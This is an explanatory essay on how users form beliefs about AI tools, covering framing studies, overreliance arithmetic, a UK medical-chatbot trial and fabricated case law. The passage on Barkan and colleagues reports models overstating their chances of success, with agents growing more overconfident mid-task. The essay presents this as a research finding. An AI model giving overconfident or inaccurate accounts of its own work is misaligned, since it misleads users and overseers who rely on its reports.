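Wording in articles seems to matter even less. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited news and explanatory articles into two versions. One said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The researchers surveyed 815 people's opinions about AI before and after reading, and found that the human-like wording had little or no immediate effect. Participants who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI did change their views, so the method could detect a change. But the survey asked about issues such as job losses, responsibility for harm and the loss of human control, and people's opinions on those may stay the same while they become more willing to trust a chatbot with a contract. The study also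 tested only a single reading session, so it can't show what years of such language might do.

Human-like design had a clearer effect when people had to learn from a tool's results. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants decide 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI, and told them after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. Humans succeeded on 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66 per cent of each, so the best strategy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

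Fifty-nine participants saw an AI that had a name, typed out its answers gradually, and was described in the active voice, as if it were a person. Another 58 saw an anonymous "black box". At the end, 34 per cent of the first group chose the AI for both hard and easy problems, compared with 15 per cent of the second. Dreyfuss and Raux explain the mistake with a model of how people learn. Someone who thinks of ability in human terms sees the AI beat people on hard problems and infers that it must also beat them on easy ones. That belief can survive a good deal of contrary evidence. The groups were small, but the result may explain why the videos in Chen and colleagues' study changed beliefs without changing overall reliance. Human-like presentation may affect how people interpret a tool's successes more than how much they trust it at the start.

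What people hear about a particular model affects their judgment of it more directly. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Each person first read a page describing the model, but for two-thirds of them the page presented an older model as a newer one or the reverse. Before using the model, people who expected a better one than they were getting rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for people who expected a worse one. After participants spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks (generating an image, writing a message to a recruiter and inventing funny acronyms), the difference in ratings narrowed but did not disappear.

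The false descriptions did not measurably change the quality of the work, which depended on the real model. However, GPT-5 did the scoring, and the human raters who checked a sample often disagreed with one another. Morabito and colleagues suggest that trust matters less here because the model produces a draft whether or not the user trusts it. When a user has to decide whether to accept advice, trusting a wrong answer is itself the mistake. The descriptions did change how people worked, though. On the acronym task, those who had read an inflated description submitted text about twice as close to the model's own wording as those who had read an unflattering one.

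### Asking the tool about its own abilities

Users who ask an AI tool whether it can do a job may get an overconfident answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 programming tasks. For each task, they asked the model for the probability that it would succeed, and separately had it attempt the task. Every model they tested overestimated its success rate. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their success, although the Claude models' overconfidence did decrease from one model to the next.

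Most models still estimated higher probabilities of success, on average, for tasks they went on to solve than for tasks they failed. A user could therefore learn something by asking a tool which of two tasks it is more likely to complete, but would be unwise to take a figure such as "90 per cent" literally.

Next, Barkan and colleagues offered the models a series of nine contracts. A model earned a dollar for a successful program and lost a dollar for a failed one, and the researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Every model remained overconfident, even though its earlier failures were visible in the same conversation. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models, learned to turn down more contracts and made more money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models' choices were approximately rational given their estimates of success,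 but those estimates were too high. As with the autobrake that does not brake, a reasonable decision rule was acting on a wrong process model.

Longer jobs are closer to what people now ask of AI agents. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both from 2025), 500 software repairs that each required many steps. After every step, they asked the model how likely it was to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. An agent's optimistic report halfway through a task may therefore be less reliable than its estimate at the start.

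*SciPredict* found the same weakness outside programming. Models rated their confidence in each prediction and how difficult and feasible it was to make, but these ratings were poor guides to whether the prediction would be right. Human experts' ratings were better. Researchers in both studies asked for numbers, whereas an ordinary user is more likely to get an upbeat sentence, which comes from the same model and gives the user even less to check.

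### Learning from experience

Experience should correct a user's wrong belief about a tool if the user sees the tool make mistakes and recognises them. Suppose a tool answers 2 per cent of someone's questions wrongly. After 20 questions, the chance that it has made no mistakes is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 per cent. If the user notices only half of its mistakes, the chance that they have noticed none is about 82 per cent. Most people in this position would therefore have seen no sign that the tool makes mistakes, though some of them would have acted on a wrong answer.

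Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT in the winter of 2024 to 2025. Among those who used such tools, 68 per cent had noticed a hallucination (a false statement presented as fact), 18 per cent said they had not, and 14 per cent weren't sure. More than half of those who had noticed hallucinations said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content. People who rely on this sign would probably miss a false date in a well-written paragraph, so the share who had received a hallucination may well be higher than 68 per cent.

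Trust stayed the same for 49 per cent of respondents, fell slightly for 20 per cent and fell a great deal for 31 per cent. Unchanged trust can be reasonable, since some people had been sceptical from the beginning. Others adjusted their trust to the stakes. One said they relied heavily on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important, complex questions about which they knew nothing. A few had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example, and one wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The survey relied on self-reports, which may not match how people behave.

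People may also judge a tool by their experience of using it rather than by its results. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, the change in a person's opinion of the model depended on whether it had met their expectations and on how capable they had come to feel while using it. The quality of the finished work did not predict the change. Someone who enjoys working with a tool and feels productive may think more highly of it afterwards, even if the finished work is mediocre.

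Even accurate lessons about one tool may not apply to another. One tool may decline to answer a question where another would guess, and this affects how far its answers can be trusted. Suppose two tools each know the answers to 60 of someone's 100 questions. If the first guesses on 5 per cent of the other 40, it will give two wrong answers, and about 97 per cent of its answers will be right. If the second guesses on 60 per cent of them, it will give 24 wrong answers, and only about 71 per cent of its answers will be right. A person who has used the first tool for a year may have learned, correctly, that its answers are nearly always right. If they switch to the second and keep that belief, more than a quarter of the answers they accept will be wrong. A wrong answer from either tool may be as well written as a right one.

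### Underrating a tool

Wrong beliefs can also lead people to underestimate a tool. People are more likely to revise their opinion after a failure than after a success. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, a wrong answer had a 46 per cent chance of changing a person's belief about how the tool would do on another question, compared with 32 per cent for a correct answer. This caution is useful when one failure predicts others, but AI tools' failures often don't. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed a business school exam but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". A person who made that mistake would be unlikely to pass the exam, but a language model that makes it may still pass.

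Dreyfuss and Raux tested the effect of such mistakes on about 900 current and expecting parents, using Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dewey was highly accurate overall but sometimes misunderstood a question. The researchers showed two groups of parents equally useless answers. One group saw misunderstandings that a person might make, and the other saw stranger ones. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, but advice on baby food brands is not.

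Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost much more trust in Dewey than those who saw the understandable ones. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39 per cent of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the other group. Few people went on to use Dewey, only 1.3 per cent of the first group and 3.3 per cent of the second. Some loss of trust was reasonable in both groups, since they had seen only failures, but the strangeness of a mistake was little evidence of how often Dewey made one.

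Experience with old versions of a tool probably also leads people to underrate it. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 because the chatbots invented references may still refuse to use one for a job that current models do well. The closest comparison is with participants in Morabito and colleagues' study who believed they were using an older model, although their belief came from a false description rather than bad experiences of their own. They raised their ratings as they worked, without fully catching up. Their low expectations did no measurable harm to their results, and on the acronym task they wrote longer messages and contributed more of their own ideas. But the experiment required them to keep using the model. Outside an experiment, a person who thinks a tool is useless can stop using it and never see the evidence that would change their mind.

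## How a wrong belief becomes an unsafe decision

A user can be wrong about an AI tool without harm if the belief never changes what they do. Suppose an online seller uses an AI tool to fill in customs forms for the parcels she sends abroad. Checking every entry against the official tariff before she posts a parcel takes time worth $10. If she skips the check and the form contains an error, the fine and the returned parcel cost her $200 on average. These figures are made up, but they are enough to work out when a wrong belief costs her money.

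### When to check

Call the cost of checking c, the loss from an unchecked error L, and the share of forms that contain an error p. Assume for now that a check catches every error. An unchecked form then costs pL on average and a checked one costs c, so the seller should accept a form without checking if

pL < c

With c at $10 and L at $200, the two costs are equal when p is 5 per cent. The seller doesn't know p, so she has to use her own estimate of the error rate, which is part of her mental model of the tool.

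Suppose she believes that 2 per cent of the forms contain an error, when the true figure is 12 per cent. She expects an unchecked form to cost her $4 on average, so she doesn't check. Each unchecked form actually costs her $24 on average, while checking it would have cost $10. This is overreliance, which means relying on a tool when its performance doesn't justify it. Now suppose she believes the error rate is 10 per cent when it is really 3 per cent. She pays $10 to check each form, although accepting it unchecked would have cost only $6 on average. This is underreliance, which means not relying on a tool when its performance does justify it. Both terms describe behaviour rather than feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that trust influences reliance, but so do other motives, such as saving time.

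The size of the mistake matters less than which side of the threshold it puts her on. If she believes 6 per cent and the truth is 12, she has badly misjudged the tool but checks anyway and loses nothing. The two kinds of mistake also differ in how much they can cost. Unnecessary checking never wastes more than $10 a form, while an unchecked form can cost her $200. (Underreliance costs more if she gives up a useful tool altogether.)

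She can also be wrong about the stakes. If she thinks she can correct a bad form later for $50, her threshold rises to 20 per cent, and she will accept the forms even though she knows that 12 per cent of them are wrong. If an error on a shipment would cost $20,000, the threshold falls to 0.05 per cent, or one form in 2,000. She could not learn from ordinary experience whether the tool is that reliable.

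In a more general version of the rule, the user does the task herself instead of checking the tool's work, and may get it wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, show that she should accept the tool's answer if her confidence in it is at least

a − λ/(1 + β)

where a is her own accuracy, λ is the cost of doing the task, and a right answer earns 1 while a wrong one loses β. The fraction plays the same part as c/L. If it equals 5 per cent, a person who never makes mistakes should accept answers that are at least 95 per cent likely to be right, as before. A person who is right 90 per cent of the time should accept at 85 per cent. Users therefore need an accurate idea of their own ability as well as the tool's. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own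 competence tended to rely on AI too little.

People's beliefs about an AI seem to drive what they delegate to it, even though they don't do this arithmetic in their heads. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found in controlled simulations that belief in an AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of delegation.

Overreliance is also harder to unlearn than excessive caution. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who can do a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it, and who learn how reliable the AI is only when they verify. This last condition is an assumption of the model, not a finding, but it fits the seller. If she expects ten errors in a hundred forms and checks them all, she will find about three and can relax, whereas without checking she learns only about the errors that customs officers catch,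 perhaps months later.

### Knowing where the tool fails

A seller can use the tool badly even if she knows its exact average error rate. Suppose that nine-tenths of her parcels contain ordinary goods, such as clothes, and the tool gets 1 per cent of those forms wrong. The other tenth contain goods with special rules, such as batteries, and the tool gets 60 per cent of those forms wrong. The average error rate is 6.9 per cent.

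| What the seller checks | Average cost per form |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $13.80 |
| Every form | $10.00 |
| Only the forms for goods with special rules | $2.80 |
| The same number of forms, all for ordinary goods | $14.60 |

If she knows only the average, she will see that 6.9 is more than 5 and check everything, which saves her $3.80 a form compared with checking nothing. Knowing which forms are risky saves another $7.20. In the last row, she spends an average of $1 a form on checks that prevent 20 cents of loss, so she would do better not to check at all. She could easily get this result by checking the forms that look hard to a person, such as long lists of clothes, and trusting the short ones.

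The sellers in the last two rows each check a tenth of their forms, so counting how often they rely on the tool would show no difference between them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses lawyers' use of AI, recommends measuring, for each tool and task, how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The second measure does show a difference, because one seller catches 87 per cent of the tool's errors and the other about 1 per cent.

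*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides people's losses along similar lines. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI's advice. The original researchers had suspected that participants relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed, but found that this caused little of the loss. Most of it came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions, which a warning to trust the AI less would not have fixed.

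*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a system's error boundary as the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. A user's mental model includes a guess at where that boundary lies, and when the guess is wrong, the user either trusts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. The paper argues that a boundary is easier to learn if it is simple to describe and if the system fails consistently on one side of it and never on the other.

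They tested this with a game set on an assembly line. Workers recruited online, 25 for each version, saw a series of objects and had to decide whether each was defective. An AI called Marvin gave a recommendation. Accepting the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Pressing a "compute" button gave the right answer but earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only when the chance of an error was below 20 per cent. The researchers generated the defects at random, so workers could not learn to spot them and could score well only by learning when Marvin failed.

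On average, workers improved with practice, though not smoothly. In one worker's task, Marvin failed on every small circle. She learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones before learning to override it on those too. She later made another mistake on a red one before she understood that colour was irrelevant. Most of her mistakes came in the first 45 rounds. Scores were lower when the boundary took two rules to describe ("red squares or small circles") instead of one, and generally also when the objects had more visible features.

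Inconsistent errors did more damage. When Marvin failed on 85 or 70 per cent of the objects covered by the rule but never on any others, the share of workers choosing correctly still rose over time. When he failed on 85 per cent of those objects and 15 per cent of the rest, the share stayed close to half. Workers who had figured out the rule should still have accepted his advice on the rest, because this gained them an average of 1 cent a round, but they would have lost 16 cents each time he was wrong. Those losses may have looked like evidence against the rule.

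The groups were small, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as likely spam. The game was also easier than real use in that it showed workers the result after every round. The boundary between what a general-purpose chatbot gets right and wrong is probably closer to the version that workers failed to learn. Llama-2 solved one football puzzle and failed an almost identical one, a pattern that fits no rule a user could state.

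Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that average scores also understate how often users meet a tool's weaknesses. He compares the tool's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons stand alternately 2 and 8 metres apart, with planks that sag more on the longer spans. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80 per cent of the distance, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Someone who considers anything over 6 metres unsafe should refuse to cross, even though the published average looks fine. If they could see the pylons, they could use the short spans and avoid the long ones. Doubling the number of pylons makes every span shorter, but the longer ones still make up 80 per cent of the distance.

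Gans assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. Developers probably have more data on the things people ask about most. If so, users meet fewer gaps than he calculates. His point about improvement holds even so, because a better tool can still be uneven.

A user who knows where an AI tool fails can sometimes avoid those situations, as well as decide when to check its output. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a strategy game with an AI that the researchers had sabotaged. In one version, the AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure enemies out of that corner and keep using the AI. The customs seller could similarly post batteries separately, so that the tool handles only the forms it is good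 at.

### When the user cannot spot the error

So far a check has caught every error, which is a generous assumption for a non-expert. Let d be the chance that the seller spots an error when she looks for one. A check now prevents an expected loss of pdL, and is worth its cost only if

pdL > c

Suppose she knows the tool gets 12 per cent of forms wrong, but recognises only 40 per cent of the errors because she doesn't understand the tariff codes. A check then costs $10 and prevents $9.60 of expected loss. Each form costs her an average of $24.40 if she checks it, including the errors she misses, and $24 if she doesn't. Both options are poor even though her belief about the tool is right.

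Paying a customs broker up to $24 a form would be worthwhile if the broker caught every error. If the broker charges more, and the user could fill in the form without the tool for less than $24, including the cost of her own mistakes, she should stop using the tool for this job.

A d of 0.4 is plausible. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode incorrect AI advice 40.0 per cent of the time when it came without an explanation, and 37.7 per cent when it came with one. These rates are not quite the same as d, because a person may suspect an error and still follow the advice. They also don't show how a customs form compares with the task in that study.

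The value of d depends on the task as well as the person. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that says whether a maze has a way out. Without further help, a person can check a "yes" only by solving the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. A route that does cross a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out, however. The person also needs to know what counts as a valid route, just as a list of tariff codes is easy to check only for someone who can read them.

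Users can misjudge d too. If the seller thinks she would spot 90 per cent of errors, she will value a check at $21.60 and feel safe once she has made it. Some people appear to check mainly whether an answer sounds plausible. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". That kind of check takes almost no effort and will miss most well-written errors.

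### Other causes of the same act

A seller who posts a form without checking it may have a false belief about the tool, or her belief may be accurate and she may have another reason for not checking. The table gives five versions of her decision. In each, she compares the loss she expects a check to prevent with the cost of checking.

| Cause | Her situation | Her comparison | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
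| Wrong belief | She thinks 2% of forms are wrong, but 12% are | $4 against $10 | Accurate information about the tool |
| Haste or fatigue | She knows that 12% are wrong, but the courier is waiting and a check would cost her $30 | $24 against $30 | More time, or a quicker way to check |
| Incentives | She is an employee who knows that 12% are wrong, but only $60 of the loss falls on her | $7.20 against $10 | An employer who rewards checking |
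| Weak checking | She knows that 12% are wrong, but would spot only 40% of the errors | $9.60 against $10 | A broker, or filling in the form without the tool |
| Reasonable gamble | She knows that 3% are wrong | $6 against $10 | Cheaper ways to recover from an error |

Someone who saw only the unchecked form could not tell which row applied, just as investigators could not establish what the driver in San Antonio believed about his car. Experiments can have the same problem. The writers in Rismani and colleagues' study had limited time, so the errors they left in their letters may reflect haste as well as their understanding of the tool.

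Researchers can separate the causes by changing the effort or the reward while keeping the tool the same. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the AI's explanation and the money on offer all affected how much people overrelied on the AI. A false belief about the AI's accuracy would not by itself explain that pattern. Fatigue can make checking more of an effort and also less useful, since a tired person probably misses more errors. Someone who has already approved dozens of requests that day may stop reading them.

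Incentives can lead even well-informed, rational people to leave an AI's work unchecked. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. The worker knows how accurate the AI is, but in the paper's numerical example, the employer loses twice as much as the worker when a task fails. Workers who are bad at catching errors may then hand over the task and check nothing, leaving the employer worse off than before the AI was available. A small difference in checking ability can determine whether a worker checks carefully or not at all. When the model limits the worker's time, some workers who would otherwise have done the task by hand also hand it over unchecked.

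In the model, more workers delegated to the AI to their employer's detriment when they believed that it succeeded 70 per cent of the time instead of the true 65. Correcting this belief would reduce their number, but not to zero, because some workers would do the same even with an accurate belief. This is a mathematical result, and it doesn't show how common such workers are in real offices.

The reasonable gamble is the easiest of the five to mistake for overreliance. Many studies count any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that it depends on luck. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI 99.999 per cent of the time, following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which reliance is appropriate if the person could expect the AI to do better. The definitions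 of overreliance and underreliance used here are strategy-graded because they compare average losses, not single results. Outcome-graded counts can even suggest overreliance when the problem is underreliance. Guo and colleagues note that people who do worse with an AI than the AI does alone have presumably relied on it too little, yet studies that find this result often attribute most of the shortfall to bad advice that people accepted.

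Hazard analysis, by contrast, considers whether the form is actually correct, so posting one with an error is an unsafe control action even if the seller had good reason to expect a correct one. An analyst would have no belief to correct in this case, but could still look for a way to limit the consequences of the error, such as using a courier that lets her amend a form before the parcel reaches the border.

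## People who ask AI tools for medical and legal advice

Someone with a bad headache who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital cannot check the answer as easily as the online seller could check a customs form against a published tariff. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models advise patients, cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, in which 32 per cent of adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

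In July 2026, a man hurt in a drunken fight went to an emergency department in Jiangsu, China. The doctor, Yu Mi, scanned his head, found no bleeding inside the skull and sent him for a tetanus injection. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *医生，豆包说你诊断错了* (2026) ("Doctor, Doubao says your diagnosis is wrong"), he soon came back and played her an answer from the chatbot Doubao, which said the scan report showed bleeding and suggested she had made a mistake. Yu explained that the high-density area mentioned in the report could be either bleeding or a calcium deposit, but the man continued to believe the chatbot at least until a neurosurgeon went through the scan in front of him. The argument took half an hour, three times as long as her usual consultation.

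That mistake wasted time, but the opposite mistake, in which a chatbot reassures someone who is bleeding, could be fatal. A single case can't show how often either happens, or whether people would make better decisions without a chatbot.

### The trial by Bean and colleagues

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. For each, they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

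The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each person completed up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group. They counted a response as identifying a relevant condition if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

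They also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with the models' responses to participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

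On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of the control group succeeded. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had flagged.

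The choice of care matters more for safety, and the chatbots made no significant difference to it. Overall, participants chose correctly about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The models were much worse at choosing care than at naming conditions. When tested without users, they chose the right care in 56.3 per cent of cases on average, so even a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have chosen the wrong care.

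### Where the right answer was lost

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69 per cent of conversations. This rate was roughly 26 percentage points lower than when the models read the full scenario. The rate in people's final answers was at least another 34 points lower.

To find out what went wrong in the first step, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and only 7 of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes.

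Two people given the haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of a model responding inconsistently to similar messages, but the messages differed in one detail that can matter. Only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Doctors ask about this because a sudden, severe headache can be a sign of bleeding, but someone without medical training may not realise that they should mention it.

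The models also made mistakes. Twice they focused on a minor detail in the user's message, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In one conversation with a British participant, a model recommended part of a US phone number and then Australia's emergency number. Some participants handled such errors well. In a kidney stone scenario, for example, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

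The larger loss came after the models made their suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so someone who picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right almost as often. Part of the loss comes from the scoring, which did not penalise wrong guesses, so a participant who copied down every suggestion would have scored better than one who tried to choose.

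Some users made mistakes when asking the AI tool a question, and others when deciding whether to accept its answer. They could accept a wrong suggestion or discard a right one. Improving the model's medical knowledge would not necessarily stop users from discarding right suggestions, since the model had already given them the right answer.

### Whether wrong mental models were the cause

The trial did not measure participants' mental models. Bean and colleagues mention them only in passing, saying that language models' sensitivity to small changes in wording makes it hard for people to form a mental model of them. Wrong beliefs about the chatbot are one possible explanation of the results, and some details fit it. Patients can expect a doctor to ask about details they leave out. If participants expected the same of the chatbot, a short first message would have seemed enough. Two participants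 also appeared to judge the chatbot as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

But a short message can have other causes. One participant seems to have held back information on purpose and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions, which is a sensible way to treat an unreliable adviser. Others may not have known which symptoms mattered. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) studied 15 people using chatbots for health information, and six worried about leaving something important out of their first message. Their belief about the tool was accurate, but it didn't help them decide which details to include. Four participants partly solved this problem by drawing on past visits to a clinic, and some older people used their old clinical notes to decide what to write.

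Low effort may also have played a part. The participants were paid £2.25 each, felt no pain and had to pick out the important symptoms from a text that deliberately included irrelevant information. This could explain some of the difference between the people and the models, but it does not explain well why the chatbot users and the control group differed, since both had the same texts and the same pay. Those two groups differed in what they consulted, and the NHS website is a good alternative to a chatbot because it presents symptoms and conditions together, so readers can recognise a symptom they had not thought to mention.

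After the task, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had chosen the right care no more often and had named relevant conditions less often. Using the tool had apparently not shown them how little it helped. The other two chatbots did not make people more willing to recommend chatbots. Participants did have some sense of how well they were doing, since they tended to be more confident when their choice of care was right.

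### Newer models

All three models in the trial date from 2024. Current models have more medical knowledge, but most studies of them leave out the user. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more than real people did. The simulated patients' scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard to identify. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss the difficulties real users have.

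ChatGPT's advice on when to seek care has improved unevenly, even when tested without users. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 cases to 22 versions of ChatGPT, ten times each. The best version, o1-mini, chose correctly between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care 74 per cent of the time. Newer versions were not better overall, though some of the models that reason before answering got better at recognising when self-care was enough.

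In 2025, another study tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, by giving them information about each case in stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time but did poorly at the earlier stage of differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A person asking a chatbot about a new symptom is usually at that stage.

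A test's format also affects its result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test in which OpenAI's health product rated 60 written cases on a four-level scale, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department. The product underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of the emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test forced the model to answer with a letter and did not let it ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that the format caused the failures.

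If they are right, the models are safer than the figure of 51.6 per cent suggests, but a free-form answer gives the user more to interpret. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of someone who writes only "I feel dizzy". The reply contains relevant medical advice but leaves the chatbot's most important questions until the end. A dizzy person may stop reading before reaching them, or may not realise that answering them is the next step.

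Chatbots can take over some of this work. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that Google researchers trained to ask for missing details. It shows its best answer so far in a separate column, so users don't overlook its questions. The researchers had 130 people discuss a health question of their own with both this version and the ordinary one, without knowing which was which. Participants rated the version that asked questions as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. These ratings don't show that anyone reached a more accurate conclusion. But the design directly addresses the first loss in Bean's trial, because users no longer need to know in advance which symptoms matter.

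It is less clear that newer tools have fixed the second loss, in which users fail to recognise or use a correct suggestion. Lutton (2026) describes a randomised study in *JAMA Dermatology* in which people without medical training looked at photographs of skin problems. Those who searched the web named the condition correctly 7.9 per cent of the time, and those who used an AI prototype did so 22.8 per cent of the time. A third group, whose suggestions came from a panel of dermatologists, was correct 36.2 per cent of the time. Better suggestions helped, but even with the dermatologists' suggestions most answers were wrong. The AI also made people more confident without improving their understanding of what to do next.

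None of these studies repeats Bean's comparison with the models of late 2026, so the size of the gap today is unknown. Huazhong University of Science and Technology studied some of the same questions in a much larger trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's listing, participants made a first guess unaided and then used either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and the researchers also planned to compare them with DeepSeek alone and with doctors. Because the trial records each person's first guess, it can show whether a chatbot changed a wrong decision into a right one or the reverse. The trial's registry record contains no results.

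### Invented court cases

A language model can produce the name, date and summary of a judgment that does not exist, and someone representing themselves in court who has never read a judgment may include it in their argument. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court dealt with such invented material. It passed 500 cases in late 2025, and those responsible include both lawyers and people representing themselves. The count leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, and it doesn't measure the share of AI-assisted filings that contain them.

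The British case of *Harber v HMRC*, decided in December 2023, shows how such a mistake happens. Felicity Harber had sold a property without telling HMRC, the UK tax authority, that she owed capital gains tax. She appealed against the penalty, arguing that her mental health and ignorance of the law gave her a reasonable excuse. In support, she gave the First-tier Tribunal the names and summaries of nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had apparently won on similar grounds, but none of the decisions was real.

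Harber told the tribunal that a friend in a solicitor's office had provided the cases, and conceded that AI might have generated them. She asked how the judges could be sure that HMRC's cases were any more genuine than hers. They replied that HMRC had supplied the full judgments, which anyone could also find on free public websites that Harber had not known existed. The tribunal found that AI had generated her cases, but accepted that she had not known this. It also dismissed her appeal.

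Harber wrongly believed that a decision with a plausible name, date and summary must exist. That belief is reasonable when a person wrote the summary, because they would normally have had to read the judgment first. Whether Harber or her friend used the AI tool, either of them could have looked up each decision by name before the document reached the tribunal.

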